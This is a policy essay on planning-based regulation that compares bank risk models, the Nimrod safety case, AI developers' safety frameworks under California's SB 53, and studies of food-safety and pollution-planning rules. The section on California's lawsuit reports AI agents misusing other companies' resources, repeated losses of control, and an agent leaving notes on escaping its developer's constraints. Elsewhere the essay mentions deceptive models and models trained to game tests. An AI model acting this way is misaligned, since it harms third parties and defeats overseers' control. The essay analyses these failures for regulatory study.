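The banks' models underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 50 to 100 loans in a portfolio of 10,000. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard rules, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them.

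An honest modelling mistake could explain some of this, but the banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they told their supervisors.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos studied American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. The banks' estimates of that borrower's chance of default should be similar, but banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to give lower ones. Across a whole portfolio, estimates of the probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point. That could raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as 33%, so a ratio of 9% would look like 12%.

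The low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. These official estimates had apparently diverged from the information the banks used to do business.

These findings are bad news for AI regulation, because banking is an easier case. Supervisors had to approve banks' risk models, and economists could check them against thousands of real defaults. There have been too few AI catastrophes to check a developer's estimate that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. The incentives also differ, since a bank gains a little from every small reduction in estimated risk, while a developer gains mainly by staying below a threshold that would require costly safeguards. Developers might therefore be tempted to understate risk less often than banks, but more strongly when a model is close to the threshold.

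The interest rates suggest that a regulator could usefully compare what a developer reports about a model with how the developer treats it when its own property is at risk. If a developer reports that an agent is reliable but won't give it access to the company's own payroll system, the regulator should ask why.

### The Nimrod safety case

People can also plan badly when they have little to gain from a false answer. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the British government asked to investigate, severely criticised it.

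He concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft's design put fuel pipes and the duct close together, which a competent safety case should have identified as a serious danger. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the case, left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". It still gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

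Haddon-Cave traced the failure largely to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who are sure they'll find no hazards have little reason to look carefully. The Nimrod had a long safety case, so a penalty for not having one would have made no difference. A penalty for bad safety cases might have helped, but only if somebody had read the Nimrod's before the fire.

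The review recommended calling such documents "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work themselves. Doing the work might make operators think about what could go wrong, whereas an outside contractor who has to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to look for reasons to say it is.

An AI developer that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe can easily form the same belief and treat its next safety case as a formality. That record is even weaker evidence of safety than the Nimrod's, because each new model can do things the previous ones couldn't.

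### Commitments that developers changed

Frontier developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to, so there is already some evidence of how well they keep to their plans. ARI concludes that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments over the past two years. A July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, similarly found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

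Both groups want stricter regulation, and ARI's article doesn't describe the episodes it refers to. The companies' own documents support the charge to different degrees.

The clearest case is Anthropic, whose first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company explained that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher considers the explanation by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, the most revealing account of why voluntary commitments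 fail. Gallagher blames market competition and self-assessment by companies, rather than negligent people.

Anthropic's argument may well be right. It also means the original plan was of little use in the situation it was written for, because strong competition was always the most likely reason a pause would be expensive.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause weakened OpenAI's commitment, but its inclusion doesn't mean that OpenAI has used it.

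Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card (a document describing a model and its safety tests). Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It had also labelled the first release experimental. Publishing a model card late is a failing, but a less serious one than releasing a model without testing it.

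ARI's claim is fair as applied to Anthropic, although Anthropic changed its policy openly and gave reasons. The evidence against the other two developers is more open to dispute. Meat plants have to reassess their plans every year, so revising a plan isn't a fault in itself. A revision should be judged by whether the developer has learned something about the hazard or only that the control is expensive.

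SB 53 doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification. Developers can therefore lawfully avoid a burdensome commitment by dropping it before they break it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, enforcing plans also makes firms less inclined to write ambitious ones. Anthropic made its change less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had supported the bill and its stated reasons concerned competitors, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the law prompted the change.

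As a remedy, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks and never lower the level of safety they require. Developers could then revise their promises, but not below these minimums. However, the regulator would draw on developers' published commitments when raising the standards, which might encourage companies to promise less. ARI partly addresses this by telling the regulator to also use its own judgement and outside research, rather than average what the industry does.

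### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation was an early test of whether a developer could be held to its own plan.

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI didn't have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it activated the associated safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety framework also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

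OpenAI disagreed, arguing that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinion of its internal experts, and was confident that it had complied with the law. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

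Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

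OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, and the model may have posed little danger. The bigger problem is that OpenAI wrote the rule, clarified it in the model's safety report, and then judged whether the model met the condition. The German banks had a similar opportunity, since their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold.

Coglianese and Lazer warned that if planning requirements are too vague, inspectors can't enforce them consistently and firms can exploit the ambiguity, but overly specific requirements take away the flexibility that justified management-based regulation. Under SB 53, the developer writes most of the specific requirements itself, so it also controls how vague they are. A simple improvement would be to interpret an unclear framework against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with unclear contracts. This would give developers a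 reason to write clearly, though perhaps also to promise less.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If the state proves this, the case will be a clear example of a firm that made plans and didn't follow them.

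According to the complaint, the agents were misusing other companies' resources in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

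A group of state attorneys general had raised similar concerns in August. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had revealed disconnected monitoring systems. According to people familiar with the company's practices, employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many fast, simultaneous evaluations. If that is accurate, OpenAI had a monitoring plan but not enough capacity to carry it out, which is a more ordinary failure than deciding to ignore the plan.

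*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. It also denies obstructing investigators and describes its dealings with the attorney general's office as constructive.

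The state is seeking penalties under its unfair competition law of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million users who relied on a misleading safety statement. Having to give up profits and a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either amount.

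### Private reasons to plan well

In the model so far, a developer worries only about fines. In practice, lawsuits, a bad reputation and unhappy staff can also be expensive, which makes a good plan more valuable to the firm. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, so they evidently saw some benefit in planning.

Concern for reputation seems to change firms' behavior quickly after an accident. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the July attack. In August it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating obstacles for competitors, and show regulators and investors that it supported safe development. A company can do useful things for selfish reasons, but the rule that best protects its lead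 won't always be the one that reduces risk the most.

Staff know about problems earlier than the public does. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Skilled researchers are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor, so managers have good reason to listen to them. SB 53 lets employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. Many employees own shares in the company, so a delay may cost them money too.

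Liability may be the strongest private incentive. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults when California filed its case. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for a court order under the unfair competition law.

But a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could spend $500 million on a control that reduces the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The control would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so the control reduces its expected liability by only $200 million. The developer would refuse to pay for the control even if the courts were certain to hold it responsible.

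Insurance could in principle fill some of this gap, because an insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge more for a dangerous operation. But Anthropic warned in its November share-sale filing that the entire insurance industry might not be able to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

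Developers therefore have the strongest private incentives to prevent harms that happen fairly often, that investigators can trace to one company, and that the company can pay for. They have much less private incentive to prevent the rare and enormous harms that SB 53 requires them to plan for.

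## What evaluations of food safety planning found

Food safety is a good place to check whether a duty to plan reduces harm, because inspectors have tested hundreds of thousands of meat samples for bacteria and public health agencies count the people who fall ill. The studies suggest that food safety rules containing a planning duty have done some good, but the evidence that the planning itself was responsible is much weaker.

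The main obstacle to measuring the effect of planning is that American regulators rarely introduced it alone. FSIS's 1996 rule for meat and poultry required HACCP plans, sanitation procedures and tests for *E. coli*, and it limited how often *Salmonella* tests could come back positive. *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella* (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017) reports that no more than 12 of 51 carcasses sampled in a chicken plant could test positive. These requirements all took effect between 1997 and 2000, so researchers who report the effect of "HACCP" on American meat usually mean their combined effect.

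### Meat before and after the rule

The simplest evaluations compare contamination before the rule with contamination afterwards. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published these early results:

| Product | Samples with *Salmonella* before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pork carcasses | 8.7% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 4.8% | 36% |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 36.4% | 27% |

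Coglianese and Lazer report that the falls ranged from about 10% to 60% across all products. They also cite a 23% drop between 1996 and 2001 in the combined rate of illness from seven kinds of bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks.

These figures show that meat became cleaner and fewer people fell ill, but they don't show why. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the comparisons don't control for anything else that changed in the same years. *Salmonella* infections had been falling in most of the United States since 1987, a decade before plants had to comply, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

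The choice of dates also matters. The national rate of *Salmonella* infection was 13.7 cases per 100,000 people in 1997 and 14.7 in 2004, so comparing only those two years would suggest that the problem had got slightly worse.

Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, summarised more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took between 2000 and 2018, and compared them with about 100,000 samples from shops. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between products and over time. Even with this many samples, they concluded that they couldn't identify the causes.

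### From cleaner chickens to fewer illnesses

The most quoted estimate of the rule's benefits is that it prevented 190,000 *Salmonella* illnesses a year. It comes from a study by Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of FSIS, described in Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). According to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, the estimate compares illnesses from broilers (chickens raised for meat) in 2000 with those in 1995.

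Over those five years, the share of contaminated broiler carcasses fell by 56%. Williams and Ebel used a model to estimate that 190,000 fewer people would have fallen ill as a result. This reduction could not have been counted directly, because laboratories confirm only about 40,000 *Salmonella* cases a year nationwide. The CDC estimates that the true number is at least 30 times higher. At that ratio, 190,000 illnesses correspond to about 6,300 confirmed cases.

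The estimate therefore depends on the link between contaminated chicken and human illness, which is plausible but hard to measure. An FSIS paper, *Serotype Incidence and Salmonellosis*, calls the outbreak evidence equivocal, partly because investigators trace few outbreaks to a particular product. A critic in the trade publication WATTAgNet complained that after fifteen years of HACCP there was still no clear way to tell whether FSIS's controls had reduced the risk to people.

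The model also can't separate the effect of the plans from that of the *Salmonella* limit, since both came into force while contamination was falling. Between 2000 and 2007, when every plant had a plan, contamination fell by only another 13%, which is a little discouraging for the plans. The researchers attributed this to HACCP having been in place for some time, which would fit a system that produces one large improvement and then levels off.

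### Swedish feed mills

The evidence from Sweden is better because *Salmonella* is so rare there that investigators can often trace an infection to its source. Between December 1981 and June 1982, a Swedish mill supplied contaminated feed to broiler farms. Wierup (2023), in *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*, reports that the mill repeatedly tested its finished feed and found no *Salmonella*, while 80 of the 197 flocks that ate the feed became infected.

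Testing a finished product often misses rare contamination. If one sample in 1,000 contains bacteria, a feed mill that tests 300 samples has only about a 26% chance of finding any. Yet a very small number of bacteria can infect a young chick.

The feed industry responded by phasing in HACCP from 1988 and formally introducing it in 1991. Mills making broiler feed had to take weekly samples at five points along the production line, including dust from the room where feed pellets cool, and to act when they found *Salmonella*. Over the next 15 years, the number of samples from all mills rose from about 4,400 a year to 10,000, while the contaminated share fell from 2.0% to 0.3%. The number of contaminated samples also fell, from about 88 a year to 30, so the mills weren't just adding tests in places that were already clean. The number of infected broiler flocks fell from about 40 a year to ten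 or fewer and mostly stayed there as chicken production nearly tripled.

This is still a before-and-after comparison, and Sweden had other strict controls. It allowed no *Salmonella* in feed, farm animals or food, and mills had heat-treated poultry feed since 1972. Farmers had to destroy infected flocks, and from 1984 the state no longer compensated them. Wierup attributes part of the decline to these financial incentives. But infections didn't fall in the four years after compensation ended. They fell once mills began using HACCP, which makes it more likely that the monitoring contributed.

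A later outbreak shows how such a system can fail when suppliers change. A company that made about three quarters of the country's feed had a plan that worked with soymeal from a safe source, but it switched to imports from plants whose *Salmonella* record was unknown or poor. In 2004 and 2005, feed from two of its mills infected 78 pig herds. Its competitors also used HACCP but mostly bought safer soymeal, and their feed stayed clean. Wierup thinks the company's ingredients were too contaminated for its controls to handle, and that it probably also managed its HACCP monitoring badly.

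### Hospital records of older Americans

If the American meat rule had a large effect on health, hospital admissions might show it. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) looked for such an effect in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers about 95% of Americans aged 65 or over. They found 27,790 hospital stays that involved *Salmonella* out of roughly 200 million between 1991 and 2004.

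They fitted a trend line that could bend at the start of 1997, after adjusting for the peak in infections every summer. This is better than comparing two dates because it takes into account that infections were already falling. Nationally, the line didn't bend, and admissions fell by about 4.6% a year both before and after 1997. The p-value for a change in slope was 0.92, so chance alone would usually produce a difference at least as large as the one they found.

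The regional results were mixed. In the Pacific states, the trend improved significantly. In three southern regions, admissions had been falling before 1997 and then levelled off. Chui and colleagues conclude that this change was statistically significant in all three, but their detailed results support that only for the East South Central region, which includes Alabama and Tennessee. They suggest several reasons why the South has more *Salmonella*, including its heat and its many chicken farms, but these don't explain why progress would stop in 1997.

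The rule may still have had an effect. As Chui and colleagues point out, they had no comparison group, and admissions might have been even higher without the rule. They also had to assume that HACCP started everywhere in the first week of 1997, but large plants had until January 1998 to put their HACCP plans into effect, and the smallest had until January 2000. These staggered deadlines would make any change in the trend harder to detect.

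The study also couldn't have detected a moderate effect. About 1.4 million Americans catch *Salmonella* each year, so 190,000 fewer illnesses would be a fall of about 14%. If admissions of older people fell in proportion, spreading that fall over the eight years from 1997 to 2004 would add about 1.9 percentage points a year to the decline. But the 95% confidence interval for the decline in those years runs from about 1.0% to 7.5% a year. The hospital records are therefore consistent with both Williams and Ebel's estimate and no effect.

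### Plants that follow their plans

Every American meat plant had to have a HACCP plan, so researchers couldn't compare plants with and without one. Economists at USDA instead asked whether plants that followed their plans more closely had less *Salmonella*.

Early results were fairly favourable. Ollinger (2004), in *The Impact of Market Mechanisms and HACCP Regulation on Food Safety Quality*, explicitly treated HACCP as management-based regulation and compared it with fixed sanitation rules and pressure from large customers. He found that customer pressure and flexible rules such as HACCP had more effect on food safety than less flexible rules.

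In *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, Ollinger and Moore (2009) analyzed data from 2000 and attributed about a third of the reduction in positive samples to required sanitation and HACCP tasks combined. They attributed the other two thirds to managers' own decisions, such as buying equipment. Nearly half of those two thirds was due to contracts in which a major customer or supplier offered a higher price, guaranteed purchases or some other benefit in return for safer meat. The legal limits on *Salmonella* also influenced managers' decisions.

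The split could understate or overstate the effect of planning. HACCP is supposed to make managers choose good controls, so if a plant bought a machine to steam-clean carcasses because of its hazard analysis, the benefit might be attributed to a management decision even though it came from planning. But careful managers probably both follow their plans and run cleaner plants for other reasons, which would make the plans look more effective than they are.

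In a later, less favourable study, *Food-safety test performance and public disclosure*, Ollinger, Bovay and colleagues (2015) analysed 841 annual records from chicken plants between 2005 and 2012. They found that how fully a plant carried out its HACCP tasks had no statistically significant effect on its *Salmonella* results. They thought this made sense because chicken plants are highly automated and rely mainly on machinery, chemicals and heat to control bacteria.

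That result is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. In the model, a plant that completed ten percentage points more of its HACCP tasks was about 14 percentage points more likely to meet a strict *Salmonella* limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points less likely to 40 points more likely. The measure also records only whether staff carried out the plan's tasks, so a plant with a bad plan could still score perfectly.

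### Publishing the names of bad plants

The same chicken plants improved a great deal after 2006 without any new planning requirement. That year FSIS began sorting plants into three categories by their *Salmonella* results. In 2008 it started publishing the names of plants with mediocre or poor results, and in 2011 it lowered the limit from 12 positive carcasses out of 51 to five.

Between 2006 and 2014, the share of broiler samples with *Salmonella* fell from about 14% to 2%, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, which linked three quarters of the decline to the timing of the disclosure policy and the tighter limit. Ollinger and colleagues estimated in the 2015 paper that plants were about 20 percentage points more likely to meet a limit one third of the original while FSIS was publishing names.

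These policies applied to all chicken plants at once, so the studies have no untreated group either. They also do not account for changes in customers' own safety standards and in the rules for recalling meat. In the 2017 report, the odds that a plant with poor results would improve the next year were 49 to 1. Some of that improvement is surely due to chance, since a plant that has an unusually bad year will often do better the next year whatever the regulator does.

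Still, the plants had HACCP plans throughout, so having plans can't explain why contamination stalled in the early 2000s and then fell so far. Ollinger and colleagues argue that as long as the public couldn't see each plant's results, plants had a reason to invest only as much as the rule required. Once FSIS published names, restaurants and shops could take safety into account when they chose a supplier. Plants still had a lot of room to improve under the planning duty, and they improved when bad results began to cost them money.

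### The juice rule

The best-designed study is about juice. In January 2001 the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, required juice processors to adopt HACCP, with deadlines from 2002 for large firms to 2004 for the smallest. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, evaluated it with CDC data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a comparison group over the same years:

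effect = (juice after − juice before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

For example, if juice illnesses fell by 500 a year while illnesses in the comparison group fell by 100, the estimate would be that the rule prevented 400 a year. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better reporting of illness. The method works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the rule.

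Minor and Parrett found that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs. This is the strongest evidence that a rule built around HACCP made people healthier.

FDA had forecast a much bigger number, about 6,040 illnesses a year. It started with outbreaks from commercial juice between 1992 and 2000, in which 783 people were known to have become ill, or 87 a year. It then multiplied the cases to account for people who never saw a doctor or were never tested. The multipliers ranged from 20 for a dangerous strain of *E. coli* to 1,071 for the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. More than half of the forecast, 3,200 illnesses a year, came from applying the *Cryptosporidium* multiplier to a single outbreak of 31 people.

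FDA's forecast is hard to reconcile with Minor and Parrett's finding. If their figure counts only reported illnesses, it is more than five times the 87 a year that FDA started from. If it includes unreported ones, it is about 8% of FDA's forecast. Part of the difference may be because FDA left out some outbreaks, such as those from home-made juice. Large outbreaks also make any annual average unstable. A 1999 orange juice outbreak accounted for 423 of FDA's 783 cases, and it happened in the few years of Minor and Parrett's data before the rule took effect.

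The bigger problem with using the rule as evidence for planning in general is that it also required processors to reduce the most relevant pathogen 100,000-fold. Processors could choose how, but FDA expected many that didn't heat-treat their juice to start doing so. FDA assumed the required treatment would eliminate *Cryptosporidium*, *Salmonella* and the dangerous *E. coli*. These three caused 5,700 of the 6,040 illnesses in its forecast, so FDA expected about 94% of the health benefit to come from using a known treatment to remove these hazards.

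The plan played a larger role in controlling hazards such as pesticide residues and broken glass, which the 100,000-fold requirement didn't cover. FDA couldn't quantify the benefits of controlling physical and chemical hazards, but thought the benefits were probably small.

The FDA estimated that a hazard analysis would cost a plant about $250 and a HACCP plan about $750, while a very small processor would pay $18,000 to $30,000 to start pasteurising. Killing bacteria accounted for most of the cost and probably most of the benefit.

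Planning may still have made the treatment more reliable. A pasteuriser protects people only while it stays hot enough, and FDA argued that regular records would reveal a gradual drop in temperature. But processors had to adopt the plan and meet the pathogen requirement together, so we can't tell from Minor and Parrett's result how much the plan added. FDA considered requiring pasteurisation without HACCP but decided against it. If it had done so for some processors, researchers could have measured the difference.

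### What carries over to AI

The food studies give little reason to expect that a planning requirement alone would prevent AI catastrophes. Food regulators got their best results from rules that also limited contamination or required a treatment. They were also dealing with known organisms that heat reliably kills, while AI developers have no similarly reliable way to remove deception from a model.

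The case for management-based regulation is better for AI hazards with a known remedy, such as badly protected model weights. The Swedish results also support checking at several stages of development instead of relying on tests of the finished model. Those tests could miss a rare but dangerous behaviour, as the mill's tests missed *Salmonella*.

Publishing comparable results for each developer seems worth copying, though it would probably have less effect than it did for chicken. Restaurants want clean chicken because their own customers could fall ill, but the worst AI harms would mostly fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. Developers could also train their models to do well on the published tests.

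Evaluating an AI planning law would be harder than evaluating any of these food rules. If, for example, planning halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 82% to 90%, so ten catastrophe-free years would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. A comparison group would also be hard to find, because the few developers near the frontier operate nationally and most would be subject to the same laws.

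Researchers could instead count smaller events, such as agents getting around their restrictions or monitoring systems failing. They would have to interpret the first few years of data carefully. When the Swedish mills began sampling more places, they found contamination they had previously missed, and the recorded rate rose. A planning law that made AI developers look harder for problems could also raise the number of reported incidents, so an early rise might mean the law was working.

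## What evaluations of chemical safety and pollution planning found

Unlike the studies of American meat, studies of toxic pollution can compare plants that had to plan with similar plants that did not. The largest found that requiring plants to plan reduced pollution, though later work is less encouraging. There is much less evidence on explosions and other major accidents.

### Fourteen states and 31,000 plants

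In the 1990s, fourteen American states required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, while the other states did not. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used this difference to study just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which larger plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. Plants report whether or not their state has a planning law, so Bennear could compare the change in releases at plants covered by such a law with the change at other plants. She also adjusted for differences in other regulation, in residents' views on the environment, and in the plants and their companies.

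The covered plants cut their toxic releases by 30% more than plants with no planning duty, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report for the Harvard project that produced the study. Coglianese and Nash put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant, based on an earlier version of the work. Covered plants were also more likely to create less waste in the first place, which regulators call source reduction.

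This is better evidence for planning than anything from food safety, because none of the laws set a legal limit like the one on *Salmonella*. But the states also required plants to file public progress reports, and four states required them to disclose how much of each chemical they used. Stavins and Miller think the progress reports helped by making plants in the same industry easier to compare. Some of the 30% may therefore be due to publicity, which also seems to have improved chicken plants.

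### Chemicals that drop out of the record

A plant has to report a chemical to the federal inventory only if it uses more than a threshold amount. If its use falls slightly below the threshold, its releases are no longer recorded, and anyone adding up the figures will count them as zero.

Stavins and Miller's project measured this problem in Massachusetts, where plants also report how much of each chemical they use. When a plant stops reporting a chemical, it can explain why on the state's form, and about a third of plants do. The researchers found that plants close to the reporting threshold were more likely to have dropped below it while still using the chemical. They used this pattern to guess why the other plants had stopped reporting.

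They give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of one and stops reporting the other because its use has fallen below the threshold. The plant's apparent progress depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the missing chemical:

| Assumed releases of the missing chemical | Plant's total | Fall from 1,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
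| None | 495 pounds | 50.5% |
| Down 5%, the average yearly fall | 970 pounds | 3% |
| Unchanged | 995 pounds | 0.5% |

Across Massachusetts, up to 40% of the reported decline in releases may have come from chemicals dropping below the reporting threshold. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that plants kept releasing those chemicals indefinitely at the last reported level. Ranking plants by their reported releases could also put a plant in the wrong quarter of the ranking 45% of the time.

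The federal thresholds apply in every state, so most of this error should cancel out when Bennear compares states. It would still matter if planning laws led more plants to drop below the thresholds, which they could, because a plant might also avoid the planning duty that way. Bennear therefore also tested whether covered plants reported fewer chemicals. The improvements she reports are in pounds released and source reduction, which suggests that missing chemicals don't explain the result.

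The inventory has other weaknesses. In EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the political scientists Kraft, Abel and Stephan point out that many plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and that companies use different methods to do so. For most of the inventory's early years, the public also had only the total pounds released. A plant that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a much more poisonous chemical would have appeared to improve.

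### More projects, but not always less pollution

In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003. They found a smaller effect, with state pollution-prevention programmes cutting the average plant's yearly releases by 11% to 15%.

Bui and Kapon studied technical help, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, not planning requirements, so their result isn't a second, lower estimate of what planning does. It shows that states could reduce pollution without making anyone plan. It also raises a possible objection to Bennear's study, since states that required plans may also have offered technical help. Bennear adjusted for other regulation but may not have captured all of it.

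Another of their findings suggests that Bennear's estimate could instead be too low. Plants reduced their releases more when plants in the same industry in other states had access to technical help or outreach. If good ideas spread like this, Bennear's comparison group benefited from the planning laws too. Suppose planning cut releases by 30% in covered plants, and the plants that copied them cut theirs by 5%. The comparison would show a difference of only about 25 percentage points instead of 30.

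Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* (2013) challenges Bennear most directly. She studied plants owned by large American companies in the S&P 500 index, using the period from 1991 to 2001. Plants in states with mandatory planning adopted more prevention practices, but she concluded that planning and reporting duties were "not causing meaningful pollution reductions". Numerical goals did reduce pollution, but only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement.

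The two studies agree that planning laws led to more prevention work, but disagree about whether pollution fell as a result. They may disagree because Ramirez Harrington studied only very large companies. Many of these probably already had environmental staff and plans, so a legal duty would add little. However, her results partly count against this explanation, because mandatory planning increased prevention work most at plants that already had experience with it.

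The results may also depend on when researchers measure them. In EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, Khanna and colleagues report that prevention projects had a "rather weak and transitory" effect on toxic releases. Projects from the previous year reduced releases, while older ones made no clear difference. The researchers attribute this to plants making the easiest improvements first and then running out of them. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* cautions that most studies of what happens after such projects have used relatively small samples.

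The same EPA collection describes a survey of 1,964 workplaces in Oregon, about 35% of which replied. Respondents with more environmental management practices carried out more prevention projects, but neither the practices nor the projects had a significant effect on environmental performance. The survey measured performance over a single year, which may be too short to show an effect. Some participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought the largest benefits might not appear until a company next designed a product or a production process.

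Bennear's study deserves the most weight because it is much larger and covers many kinds of plants. Planning laws probably reduced pollution somewhat, but the 30% estimate could be too high, and the effect may have faded. The evidence that planning leads to more projects is stronger than the evidence that it reduces pollution, so judging an AI law by how many safety measures developers adopt could overstate how much it improves safety.

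### Massachusetts plants that were free to ignore their plans

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act is unusual because it requires plants to write plans but not to carry them out. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a plant that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse how they flow through its operations and plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, and the plant sends planning reports to the state. The plan itself is confidential, so neighbours can't press the plant to follow it.

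In a survey, about 80% of facilities had still carried out at least some projects. That is encouraging, but the figure could include facilities that made only one cheap change out of twenty.

Between 1990 and 1999, the use of toxic chemicals by Massachusetts firms fell by 41% and toxic emissions fell by 87%, more than the national average. The state claimed its law was at least partly responsible. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also did better than average without a comparable law, so something else in the region may have helped.

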